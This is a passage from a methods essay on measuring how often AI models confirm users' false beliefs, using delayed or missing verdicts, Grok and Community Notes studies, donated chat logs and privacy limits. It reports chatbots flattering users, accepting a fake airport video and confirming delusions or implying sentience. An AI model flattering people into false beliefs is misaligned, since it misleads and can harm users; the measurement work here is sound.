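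False beliefs can take longer to expose than true ones take to confirm. If a new release did cause an outage, as someone believes, rolling it back ends the outage within the hour. Otherwise, someone still has to find the real cause, such as an expired certificate. Other beliefs can be proved false sooner than they can be confirmed. "The bank won't cut rates this year" can prove false in March, but nobody can confirm it before the end of December. In a log full of beliefs like this one, early estimates of the share that are false would be too high.

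Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when estimating what share of patients die in an outbreak. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which death reports lag three weeks behind case reports and cases double every two weeks. Dividing deaths by cases then gives a figure about 2.8 times too low. Estimates from a fast-growing assistant's logs have this problem too, because most of the conversations are recent.

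Leaving out patients whose outcome is unknown helps only if deaths and recoveries become known at similar speeds. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* used this method in Wuhan in January 2020. Based on 4 deaths and 25 recoveries, it estimated a 14% risk of death in hospital, and warned that this would be too high if deaths continued to be reported but recoveries did not. The 7.1% figure comes from the same calculation.

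Missing verdicts distort the false-confirmation rate less. The assistant left 1,800 false beliefs unconfirmed. If verdicts have arrived for a fifth of those as well (360), the early rate is 240 out of 600, or 40%, which is correct. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, simulated a classifier whose positive cases took about 12 times as long to confirm as its negative ones. The measured share of positives it caught was off by an average of 0.3 percentage points over 200 runs, although single runs varied by several points.

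That protection disappears if the assistant's reply affects how soon the truth comes out, as in the calf-pain example, where users told to get checked had their scans sooner.

### Waiting before counting

The simplest remedy is to wait the same length of time, such as 90 days, before counting each conversation. This assumes that nearly all verdicts of both kinds arrive in that time, and that the company is allowed to keep conversations that long. If 95% of the true verdicts and 80% of the false ones were in by day 90, the false share would be 13.8%, which is closer to 16% but still too low.

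The researcher should group verdicts by the date of the conversation. Grouping them by arrival date would mix quick verdicts on this month's conversations with slow ones on last winter's. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* similarly recommends arranging outbreak data by the date symptoms began rather than the date of the report.

Evaluators should wait until a forecast's deadline to score it, even if it comes true early. "The bank will cut rates by the end of June" can come true in April but can't prove false until July, so a count of resolved forecasts like this one in May would contain only successes.

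Online advertisers can wait to learn whether a click led to a purchase or similar action (a conversion), because most conversions are quick. In a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, most come within a day and the rest within 12 days, according to *MTL-MHOL* (2026). A study of diagnoses or workplace decisions might have to wait six months for outcomes, and would then describe what the assistant was doing six months earlier.

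### Weighting the early verdicts

A researcher who doesn't want to wait can learn the arrival speeds from an older month whose verdicts are all in. If 20% of false verdicts and 50% of true ones arrived within 30 days in that month, each early false verdict stands for five false beliefs and each early true one for two:

- false: 240 / 0.20 = 1,200
- true: 3,150 / 0.50 = 6,300

This recovers the 16%. If the speeds are right, chance adds a margin of error of about 1.6 points. A wrong speed could shift the estimate more. If 15% of false verdicts had arrived, the same 240 would imply 1,600 false beliefs, or 21% of the 7,500. If 25% had arrived, they would imply 960, or 13%.

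Every verdict eventually arrives, so the two weighted counts should add up to about 7,500. If they don't, at least one of the speeds is wrong.

To measure how quickly verdicts arrive, someone has to record when each one first became available. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) did this for a database of armed conflict by comparing weekly copies saved over 11 months to find the week each event first appeared. The older month also has to be complete, or the slowest verdicts will be missing and the delays will look too short. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* put the average time from first symptoms to death at 18.8 days but, with only 24 early deaths to work from, couldn't rule out an average as long as 49.7 days.

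Prati and de Faria instead count each waiting case at its estimated probability of being positive. These estimates can be wrong because they come from cases that already have verdicts. A model trained on the 3,390 early verdicts would give waiting beliefs an average chance of about 7% of being false, but 23% of them are false (960 of 4,110). In the simulation described above, where the uncorrected figure was almost right, their correction made it 5.5 points too high.

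### Modelling the delay

Time-to-event models can use conversations of every age because they track when verdicts arrive instead of applying a single cut-off. The standard tool, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, calculates the share of cases still waiting after each day. *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* points out that the estimator assumes the event will eventually happen in every case. A researcher who applied it only to "false" verdicts, and treated beliefs already found true as censored, would be assuming that those beliefs could still turn out false. The model therefore has to treat the two verdicts as competing outcomes.

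Delayed outcomes are also a well-studied problem in advertising. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, studied conversions that came up to a month after the ad. His model estimates both the chance that a click will ever lead to a conversion and how long any conversion will take. If a click has not yet led to a conversion, it probably never will if the click is old, but it is too early to tell if the click is recent.

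An advertiser never receives a message that someone has decided not to buy. Verdicts can arrive either way, so a log study needs two delay curves. If q is the share of confirmed beliefs that are false, and S_F and S_T are the shares of false and true ones still waiting, then

chance that a waiting belief is false = q × S_F / [q × S_F + (1 − q) × S_T]

On day 30 of the invented example, this is 0.16 × 0.8 / (0.16 × 0.8 + 0.84 × 0.5), or 23%. In practice nobody knows q yet, so the software starts with a guess, calculates this chance for every waiting belief, re-estimates q and the curves as if each belief were partly false, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) fit their advertising model this way in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*.

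A few false beliefs with quick verdicts can produce the same number of false verdicts so far as many with slow ones. The 240 false verdicts could come from 1,200 false beliefs if a fifth of their verdicts have arrived, or from 480 if half have arrived. In the second case, the final false share would be 6.4%. Only later arrivals, older months or an assumption about the shape of the curve can separate the two cases. Chapelle assumed exponential delays, under which a conversion that is still to come is equally likely to arrive in the next hour whether a minute or a week has passed. Yoshikawa and Imai object that real delays often follow a regular cycle and differ from case to case, so they estimate the shape from the data.

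Late verdicts fit a smooth curve even less well. No verdict on an interest-rate forecast arrives until the central bank meets, and then they all arrive at once. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) found that conversion delays at Google also differ between advertisers and change over time. Forecasts, diagnoses and workplace beliefs should at least have separate curves.

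### Early substitutes for the verdict

A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant may need an answer within weeks. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to predict a slow outcome from quick ones. Researchers use older data to learn how early results predict the final outcome, then compare the groups in a new experiment on their predicted outcome, called the surrogate index. In a California job-training experiment, results from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

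For an assistant, the early results might be whether the user came back within a week to dispute the reply, asked the same question again or undid the work. The method then needs three assumptions:

- The two groups of users are comparable, which random assignment takes care of.
- The early results capture the whole effect of the version on the final outcome.
- Early results predict the outcome in the new experiment as they did in the older data.

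Sycophancy can break the last two. Suppose 30% of users who receive a false confirmation from the old version come back within a week to complain. The new version gives as many false confirmations but words them more persuasively, and only 15% come back. An index built on complaints would show false confirmations falling by half.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports what 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, agreed about such substitutes. Short-run and long-run effects usually point the same way. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content. When Facebook removed some of its quality safeguards for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. These results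 are about how much people used a product, not how accurate it was, but sycophancy could plausibly follow the same pattern, since agreement pleases people immediately and the harm comes later.

The experts also warned that a substitute learned from one kind of change can mislead when applied to another, that it goes out of date, and that its margins of error are often too narrow. They saw no way to validate a substitute without some long-run experiments. A developer who relies on early signs would still have to follow some conversations until the verdict arrives.

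### When the model changes during the wait

Assistants change faster than many verdicts arrive. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the earliest retirement date for each current model, generally one year after release. Those dates imply that recent Opus models came out 42 to 70 days apart: Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. With a 90-day wait, a conversation with Opus 4.7 on 27 May, its last day as the newest Opus, could not be counted until 25 August, a month after Opus 5 came out.

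A late verdict still counts for or against the model that wrote the reply. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) applies the same rule to other prediction systems, scoring each case on the prediction the model made when the case arrived, regardless of what the model has learned since.

Providers usually keep older models available for a while, so a late replay may still be possible. OpenAI plans to end developers' standard access to GPT-5, released in August 2025, on 11 December 2026. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 exactly a year after release, and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they are studying when those models are retired. The grader can also be retired. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, which labelled the conversations in its guidance study, on 30 November 2026. An outside team that had used it would need a new grader and have to regrade some old conversations to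 check that the labels still matched.

Arrival speeds learned on one model may also be wrong for the next. Suppose a new version in the invented example confirms the same 1,200 false beliefs but sounds more reassuring, so only 10% of the false verdicts have arrived after 30 days. Weighting those 120 verdicts by the old speed gives an estimate of 600 false beliefs. The developer's estimate of false confirmations would fall by half because users were taking longer to discover the mistakes. The earlier check would reveal the error, since the weighted counts would add up to 6,900 instead of 7,500.

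How quickly a verdict arrives can change after the conversation has ended. For example, a user whom one model reassured in May may ask its successor in June and then go for a scan. Sigerson and colleagues list treatments that keep changing during an experiment among the problems that platforms haven't solved. Randomly assigning users to two versions running at the same time removes differences in season and news, but the versions themselves can still affect how quickly verdicts arrive.

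### What an interim report should show

To extend the invented example, suppose a developer publishes figures at the start of July. Each month has 7,500 confirmed beliefs and will end with a false share of 16%. The March figures include verdicts from the first 90 days after each conversation, and the May figures include those from the first 30.

| Month of conversation | Model version | Verdicts in | False share so far | Possible final false share |
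|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 100% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| March | A | 93% | 13.8% | 12.8% to 20.2% |
| May | B | 45% | 7.1% | 3.2% to 58.0% |

A reader who saw only the share of beliefs found false so far would conclude that version B was about twice as good as version A. The low end of each range assumes that every belief still awaiting a verdict will prove true, and the high end assumes that every one will prove false. The range for May is too wide to guide a decision, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about how quickly verdicts arrive. The developer can report a weighted estimate beside it and state which month and model version the arrival speeds came from.

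The false-confirmation rate needs its own range because it also depends on beliefs that the assistant didn't confirm and that still await a verdict. If those verdicts arrive at the same speeds as verdicts on confirmed beliefs, the counts on day 30 are consistent with a final rate anywhere from 10% to 92%, even though the early figure of 40% happens to be right.

Each row should stay open to revision until the last verdict arrives. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a project that collects new estimates of coronavirus variants every week for the previous 31 days, because laboratories are still reporting samples from that period. A developer could similarly revise the figures for each month of conversations and keep the earlier figures public, so that readers can see how far off the first ones usually are.

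## Verdicts that never arrive

A company will eventually learn whether the central bank cut rates, but it will probably never find out whether most of its users' rumours, self-diagnoses and theories about colleagues were true, because nobody checks them.

The social network X gives some idea of how much goes unchecked. Anyone can tag xAI's chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true, and Grok answers in public. Volunteers also write Community Notes, short comments that X displays under a misleading post once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Researchers can therefore match Grok's answer about a post to what the volunteers wrote about it.

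### How few posts anyone checks

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about between March and May 2025. Only 4.9% received any note. The notes that X displayed appeared a median of 21 hours after the post, while Grok typically answered within three minutes of being asked. Even among posts that people had asked Grok to verify, X displayed a note on only 2.2%. The study did not assess whether Grok's answers were right.

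In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) looked only at requests to verify a post. They sampled requests from January and February 2026 and checked for notes at least seven months later. Of the 29,294 posts, 84.4% had no note and 3.3% displayed one. Waiting longer would have found few more posts with notes, because 99.5% of the posts that got a note had their first one within a week of the first question to Grok.

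The checking is also one-sided. Volunteers can write a note saying that a post is accurate, but X's rules never allow such a note to appear under the post. They wrote 2,981 of these notes on these posts anyway. Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims either. Wack and Warren found that about 8% of verdicts across 39 organisations were "true". A log study that relied on these sources would have far more verdicts against users' beliefs than in their favour.

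Treating the unchecked posts as true would be a serious mistake. Grok rated 9,785 of the posts true, and X displayed a note on only 1.6% of those. Wack and Warren used a model from another company, Perplexity, to check a sample of them. It rated 28 of the 177 posts it could resolve as inaccurate, which is 16%, or ten times the share that carried a note.

Displayed notes are more useful for estimating how many falsehoods Grok accepted. Wack and Warren's percentages imply that about 800 posts had both a displayed note and a verdict of "true" or "false" from Grok. Grok had called 152 of them (19%) true. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports a similar finding from an earlier study. Of the posts that Community Notes deemed misleading, Grok and Perplexity called between 21% and 28% true.

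A displayed note doesn't always mean that the post was false, however. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify the 171 notes on those 152 posts. It labeled 57% as disputing the post's central claim and 37% as objecting to its framing, adding context, correcting a detail or pointing out that the facts had since changed. Dropping the 58 posts with a note of the second kind would lower the 19% to about 13%, assuming that all the notes on posts Grok called false disputed the central claim.

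The timing of replies also matters, because Grok can read the notes. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined Grok's replies about an AI-generated video from June 2025 that supposedly showed Tel Aviv's airport in ruins. Before a note appeared, 31% of the replies accepted the video as showing damage at that airport. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its first known sighting and did so 67 times. A researcher who matches replies to notes should therefore count only replies posted before the note appeared.

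Having professional fact-checkers rate a sample of posts avoids relying on what volunteers choose to check. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand did this for 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. According to Wack and Warren, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3% in a later version with 188 posts. Grok may be almost as consistent with the fact-checkers as they are with one another. But if two fact-checkers disagree on about four in ten posts, a rating from only one of them is weak evidence of whether Grok was right.

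### Why these figures don't measure sycophancy

Someone who asks "@grok is this true?" hasn't stated a belief, so a wrong yes doesn't count as a false confirmation. Many of these users probably doubt the post, in which case a wrong yes contradicts them. Wack and Warren's coding model classed 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or containing no real question. Some of these users were mocking the poster, and a sycophantic reply to them would call the post false.

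The person who posted the airport video insisted that it was real and tagged Grok to prove it, but Grok contradicted them. Grok then accepted the video as real in replies to some of the people who simply asked. This is only one case, but it shows why an error rate can't substitute for a rate of sycophancy.

The Grok figures are more like the result of a neutral replay. To estimate excess confirmation, a researcher would also need Grok's replies to messages that took a side, such as "This is obviously real, @grok, tell them". Wack and Warren searched for phrases such as "is this true", so their sample will contain few such messages. Bobek and colleagues' sample should contain more, since people were challenging a view or looking for arguments to support one in 12.5% of the messages to Grok.

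Popular posts would allow an especially good comparison. Grok replied 312 times about the airport video alone, so a researcher could compare its replies to people who asserted the claim with its replies to people who only asked about it. The comparison should use messages sent within the same hour, so that Grok had similar information.

### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when the cases that receive a verdict differ from those that don't. It affects the false-confirmation rate when false beliefs that the assistant confirmed are more or less likely to be discovered than those it didn't confirm.

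In the invented example of 10,000 conversations, the assistant confirmed 1,200 of 3,000 false beliefs. The table shows what a researcher would see if only some of the 3,000 were ever found to be false.

| Invented example | All false beliefs | 20% of confirmed and 60% of unconfirmed come to light | 60% of confirmed and 20% of unconfirmed come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant confirmed | 1,200 | 240 | 720 |
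| Assistant did not confirm | 1,800 | 1,080 | 360 |
| Apparent false-confirmation rate | 40% | 18% | 67% |

The assistant's behaviour is the same in every column. The size of the error follows a simple rule if the rate is written as odds, meaning confirmed false beliefs divided by unconfirmed ones:

apparent odds = true odds × (chance that a confirmed false belief comes to light ÷ chance that an unconfirmed one does)

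The true odds are 1,200 / 1,800, or 0.67. Dividing them by three gives 0.22, a rate of 18%, and multiplying them by three gives 2, a rate of 67%. As with late verdicts, the rate is right on average if the two chances are equal. If they aren't, a bigger log makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

Missing verdicts could bias the measured rate in either direction. In the calf-pain example, users whom the assistant reassures may never have a scan, so their false beliefs are never confirmed as false and the rate looks too low. But if the assistant agrees that a new product will sell, the user may launch it and find out that it doesn't. If the assistant objects, the user may drop the idea, and nobody learns that it would have failed, so the rate looks too high. The most extreme bias comes from checking only one kind of reply, as the expert panel at Penda did when it reviewed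 red alerts but no green ticks.

Bias can also arise when the reply has no effect on who checks. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts on X about vaccines that volunteers had flagged as misleading, and asked 382 people how believable the posts were and how hard they would be to check. X displayed a note on 10.5% of the posts that seemed easy to check, but on only 4.6% of those that seemed both hard to check and believable. Volunteers wrote roughly as many notes on the harder posts, but fewer people rated those notes, so fewer notes met the standard for display.

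An assistant is probably also more likely to accept a believable falsehood than an obvious one. Suppose that, in an invented set separate from the 10,000 conversations, it confirms 20% of 1,000 false beliefs that are easy to check and 60% of 1,000 believable ones that are hard to check. The false-confirmation rate across all 2,000 is 40%. If verdicts arrived at the same rates as those notes, about 105 of the easy falsehoods and 46 of the hard ones would receive verdicts, and the rate measured from those cases would be only 32%.

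Public attention has an even larger effect. In Wack and Warren's data, volunteers wrote a note on 34.4% of posts in the most-liked fifth and 1.2% of those in the least-liked fifth. Many beliefs in private chats concern one family or one office and get no public attention.

### How a reply can hide the truth

An assistant can reduce checking by other people as well as by its user. Indicator, a news site, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's launch on X to project later activity on Community Notes. Over the next three months, requests for notes, active contributors, notes and ratings were all lower than projected. Something else may have changed at the same time, so this doesn't prove that Grok was responsible.

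Bobek and colleagues found no sign of such an effect on individual posts. The number of questions people had asked Grok about a post didn't significantly predict whether X would display a note on it. But Grok's typical reply had only 44 views, so most people who might have written or rated a note never saw the reply. Confirmation should matter more in a private chat, because the person the assistant reassures is often the only one who can check.

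Sometimes acting on a belief removes the evidence of whether it was true, which computer scientists call the selective labels problem. The usual example is bail. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Now suppose a user believes that a worn pump is about to fail. The assistant agrees, the user replaces the pump, and nobody learns whether the old one would have lasted. If the assistant had disagreed and the user had kept the pump, they would have seen it keep running and learned that the belief was false. If every user acted this way, the only false beliefs with verdicts in the log would be the ones the assistant had disputed, and the false-confirmation rate would appear to be 0%.

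This is worse than a missing verdict, because there may be no fact left to find. The inspectors who examined West Midlands Police's advice on the football match faced the same difficulty. Sometimes there is substitute evidence, as when an engineer could run the old pump on a test bench. Otherwise, a researcher can look for people who held the belief but couldn't act on it, such as users who have no spare pump and must wait a month for one. If having a spare is unrelated to the pump's condition, the pumps that stay in use show how often such beliefs are false.

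Forecasts of interest rates don't have this problem, because the central bank's decision doesn't depend on what one user does. This difference is one reason to report results for forecasts separately from those for plans and repairs.

Ordinary deletion removes evidence too. By August 2026, Wack and Warren could no longer retrieve 11.5% of the posts from their original sample, because someone had deleted them, made them private or taken them down. If people are quicker to delete posts that turn out to be false, the posts that remain will be more accurate than the original set.

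### Weighting by the chance of a verdict

A researcher who knows how likely each kind of false belief is to come to light can correct the count by weighting, as with late verdicts. With chances of 20% and 60% in the invented example, the estimated numbers of false beliefs are:

- confirmed: 240 / 0.2 = 1,200
- not confirmed: 1,080 / 0.6 = 1,800

This restores the correct rate of 40%. For late verdicts, the chances came from an older month whose verdicts had all arrived, but if some verdicts never arrive, no month is ever complete. The log records that the assistant confirmed 7,500 beliefs, but not how many of those were false, so it can't directly show that 20% of the false ones were discovered.

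Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a solution for medical tests in 1983. Doctors often send patients who test positive for a more invasive examination and leave most of the others alone, which makes the test look better at finding disease than it is. Begg and Greenes assumed that, among patients with the same test result, those examined further were as likely to be ill as the rest. The matching assumption for a log is that, among beliefs that received the same kind of reply, true and false ones are equally likely to receive a verdict.

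If that holds in the invented example, verdicts arrive for 20% of all confirmed beliefs and 60% of all unconfirmed ones, whether true or false. The researcher can then apply the share found false to the whole group:

| Invented example | Beliefs | With a verdict | Found false | Share false | Estimated false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant confirmed | 7,500 | 1,500 | 240 | 16% | 1,200 |
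| Assistant did not confirm | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,080 | 72% | 1,800 |

The estimate is 1,200 out of 3,000, or 40%, and every number it uses is in the log or the verdict file.

Community Notes show how the assumption can fail. Suppose false beliefs get verdicts at the same rates as before, but true ones are only a quarter as likely to get one (5% for confirmed true beliefs and 15% for unconfirmed ones). The share found false then rises to 43% among confirmed beliefs and 91% among unconfirmed ones, and the corrected rate is 59% instead of 40%. If the only verdicts were displayed notes, which never label a claim true, the share found false would be 100% in both groups. The correction would then give 75%, which is the share of all beliefs that the assistant confirmed.

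The assumption is easier to defend within narrow groups, such as minor health complaints or claims about a named company. In the invented set of easy and believable falsehoods, weighting each group to account for its chance of a verdict corrects the apparent 32% to 40%. But narrow groups can have very few verdicts. If only 1% of a group's beliefs get a verdict, each verdict stands for 100 beliefs, and a single mistaken fact-check can noticeably change the result. If a group never gets any verdicts, as may be the case for rumours that reach only forty people, weighting cannot correct for the missing data.

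### Worst-case bounds

A developer can avoid these assumptions by reporting the most extreme results that the missing verdicts would allow. Suppose that in the invented example 3,000 of the 7,500 confirmed beliefs eventually receive a verdict, of which 420 are "false", and the other 4,500 never receive one. The false share of confirmations could then be anywhere between

- 420 / 7,500 = 5.6%, if all 4,500 were true
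- (420 + 4,500) / 7,500 = 65.6%, if all 4,500 were false.

The range is 60 percentage points wide because 60% of the confirmed beliefs have no verdict. Unlike the range in an interim report, it won't narrow with time. The false-confirmation rate is also uncertain. If 1,000 of the 2,500 unconfirmed beliefs have verdicts and 720 of those are "false", the rate could be anywhere from 16% to 87%.

Displayed Community Notes give an even wider range. If a displayed note always meant that a post was false, the share of Grok's "true" answers that were wrong could be anywhere from 1.6% to 100%, because X displays nothing to confirm that a post was true.

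A mild assumption narrows the range. Among the 3,000 confirmed beliefs with a verdict, 14% were false. If the developer assumes that the share among the other 4,500 is between half and three times that, the overall share is between 10% and 31%. Readers who think three times is too low can redo the calculation with a higher number. They couldn't do that with a single corrected estimate unless the developer also published the assumptions behind it.

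### Random audits

The best way to reduce this uncertainty is to check a random sample of the unchecked beliefs. Suppose the developer investigates 300 of the 4,500 in the invented example and finds that 52, or about 17%, were false. At that rate, 780 of the 4,500 would be false. Adding the 420 already known gives 1,200, or 16% of all confirmed beliefs, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The sample has narrowed the range from 60 points to about five. A similar audit of unconfirmed beliefs would provide the remaining data needed to calculate the false-confirmation rate.

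Some audits will leave cases unresolved. If 60 of the 300 remained unresolved and 42 of the other 240 were false, the worst-case range would run from 14% to 26%. That is still much narrower than before, and it doesn't depend on the unresolved cases resembling the others.

An audit also provides the chances needed for weighting. Judging by the audit, 420 of about 1,200 confirmed false beliefs, or 35%, came to light without it. The developer could use that figure to weight verdicts in later months instead of repeating the audit, but would need to update it when the model changed, as with the arrival speeds of late verdicts.

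How to audit a belief depends on its subject. For rumours, the developer could pay fact-checkers to investigate a random sample, including ones that hardly anyone saw. For beliefs about work, a company could review a random sample of closed incidents. Health beliefs are harder to audit because telephone follow-up, like that in the 2026 Penda trial, usually can't settle a diagnosis, and scanning people who have no medical reason for it would be expensive and could do harm.

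Wack and Warren did a small audit of this kind when they used Perplexity to check Grok's verdicts. Perplexity rated as inaccurate 28 of 177 posts that Grok had called true and 142 of 178 that it had called false. Scaling these shares up to all the posts Grok called true or false suggests that it accepted about 1,550 of 8,900 false posts, or 17%. That is between the 13% and 19% obtained from displayed notes.

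Fewer than one in ten of those false posts had received a note, yet the notes gave about the same result as the audit. A false post seems to have been about as likely to get a note whether Grok had called it true or false, which makes sense if few volunteers saw Grok's replies. The agreement isn't conclusive, because Perplexity's model may miss some of the same falsehoods as Grok, and the calculation leaves out posts on which Grok gave a mixed answer. Still, the comparison suggests that sparse verdicts can be good enough when the assistant's reply doesn't influence who checks, which is much less likely to be true in private chats.

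### People who come forward

Some users later recognise that a chatbot encouraged a false belief, and they give researchers the conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* is based on 19 such logs, containing 391,562 messages. The donors were people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or their relatives. The researchers advertised a survey and worked with the Human Line Project, a support organisation that had documented almost 300 cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026).

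These logs contain unusually good evidence about individual cases. Journalists had investigated and corroborated some of the events that users described. The logs also include many conversations with the same person, which most research on chat logs can't examine.

Donated logs can't show how often chatbots confirm delusions. Donors have to recognise the problem and be willing to share very private messages, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. People whose chatbot talked them out of a strange idea have little reason to answer a survey about harm. Suppose, in another invented example, that 1,000 people bring a delusion to a chatbot, which confirms it for 400 of them and challenges it for 600. If 5% of the first group and 0.5% of the second donate their logs, the researchers will receive 23 logs, and the chatbot will have confirmed the delusion in 20 of them.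 The false-confirmation rate would appear to be 87% instead of 40%.

The paper reports signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in one passage and more than 70% in another. Both figures come from the chats of people for whom something had already gone badly wrong, so they are weak evidence about other users. They are also weak evidence about newer models, because about 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

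Comparisons within the logs are more informative, since they don't require donors to resemble other users in how often they were misled. For example, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply within the next three messages that it was sentient. The pattern might be weaker among people who were never harmed, and it doesn't prove that the user's message caused the claim, but it gives researchers something specific to test with replays. Donated logs could also help test a grader, because a grader that misses many of their confirmed delusions will probably miss subtler cases elsewhere.

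Users who return to the same chat to report what happened are another self-selected group. The messages of regret that Sharma and colleagues found came from people who had noticed a problem and chose to tell Claude. The researchers found no users whose value judgements had come to conflict with their own values, but they warn that this could happen without the person noticing.

Trends in the conversations users choose to share are also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had submitted as feedback, the proportion with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become worse in this respect, but the mix of people sending feedback may also have changed. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

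A developer can measure how much users who return differ from those who don't by asking a random sample of the second group the same question. In the invented example, suppose that 75 of the 7,500 users whose beliefs the assistant confirmed come back to report the outcome, and 60 of them say they had been wrong. That is 80%, compared with 16% of all 7,500. If the developer contacted 300 of the others at random and all of them answered accurately, about 46 would say they had been wrong, or 15%.

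## What privacy allows to be linked and kept

To learn that the user with the sore calf had a blood clot, a researcher has to find that person's scan in a hospital's records. This requires keeping an identifier, such as a name or an email address, attached to the conversation until the diagnosis is available. Good privacy practice, however, is to remove identifiers early and delete conversations once they have served their purpose.

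Measuring sycophancy conflicts least with privacy when the ground truth is public. To check a forecast about interest rates, a researcher needs the claim, the date and the assistant's reply, but not the user's name. Diagnoses and disputes at work are harder to check because the ground truth is in files about particular people.

### How long providers keep conversations

The retention periods below come mainly from OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* and *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. The 90-day minimum is from OpenAI's app listing on Slack, and the Gemini figure is from the newsletter MRXplorations. An API lets a company build a model into its own software.

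| Type of use | How long the provider keeps conversations |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude, personal | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; de-identified data for up to 5 years if the user allows training |
| Gemini, personal | 18 months by default; users can choose from 3 to 36 months |
| ChatGPT, business workspaces | As long as the customer chooses, with a 90-day minimum; deleted chats for up to 30 days |
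| Claude, business workspaces | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude API | 30 days, or not at all under a zero-retention agreement |
| OpenAI API with zero retention | Not at all once the model has replied |

Exceptions apply for legal duties and suspected misuse. Qualifying organisations, including hospitals that use ChatGPT for Healthcare, can set their own retention periods, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

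A company that keeps logs for 30 days would still have the conversation when the outcome arrives for the calf scan (8 days), the outage review (two weeks) and the March interest-rate decision (16 days), but not for an end-of-year forecast or a diagnosis that a specialist corrects after six months. In the invented example of 10,000 conversations, 7.1% of confirmations appear to be false based on the verdicts in by day 30. The real figure is 16%, but the company would never learn this if it deleted every conversation on that day and kept nothing else.

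The data that companies keep longest are often the least useful for measuring sycophancy. Anthropic keeps training data for five years, but these data are de-identified and come only from users who allow training. It also keeps feedback chats for five years, but users choose which chats to submit. In personal accounts that keep everything until the user objects, people may delete the conversations that embarrass them most.

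A company can avoid much of the problem by grading each reply straight away and storing a short record instead of the transcript. The record would hold the proposition, the date, the model version and whether the assistant confirmed the belief. It needs no identifier for a forecast, but for a diagnosis it needs a code that leads back to the patient. Once the text is deleted, nobody can replay the conversation or check the grader's label, so the company would have to do both beforehand.

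### What Clio can count

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, analyses private conversations without researchers reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations whose answers have similar meanings.
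3. It discards any group with too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. Another model writes a title and a summary for each remaining group.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Researchers see only the descriptions and counts, but authorised staff, such as those who investigate misuse, can open individual examples. Clio correctly categorised 94% of 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics were known. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

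An analyst could ask how often Claude agreed with users who blamed their calf pain on a muscle. The output might show that 2,300 users did this and that Claude agreed with 1,900 of them. A hospital couldn't join its list of blood clots to those totals, because they contain no records of individual patients. The join would have to happen before the conversations are grouped.

For now, Anthropic shares data with outside researchers only if nobody can match it to information about the same person held elsewhere. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) calls this "no linkage" and lists it as one of three tests for each release. Each study also draws a new random sample, so researchers can't follow the same users over time.

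Clio could still help when the outcome is public. If 2,000 people expected a March rate cut, Clio could count how many of them Claude agreed with, and the central bank's announcement would settle all 2,000 forecasts at once. This works only for beliefs shared by enough people to meet the minimum group size.

Mistakes in the labels are hard to find when nobody can read the conversations. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups tested their questions on WildChat first, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Anthropic also warns that if a question requires the model to name a problem, the model will find one in every conversation. A question about false confirmations would therefore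 need to allow the answer "no checkable belief".

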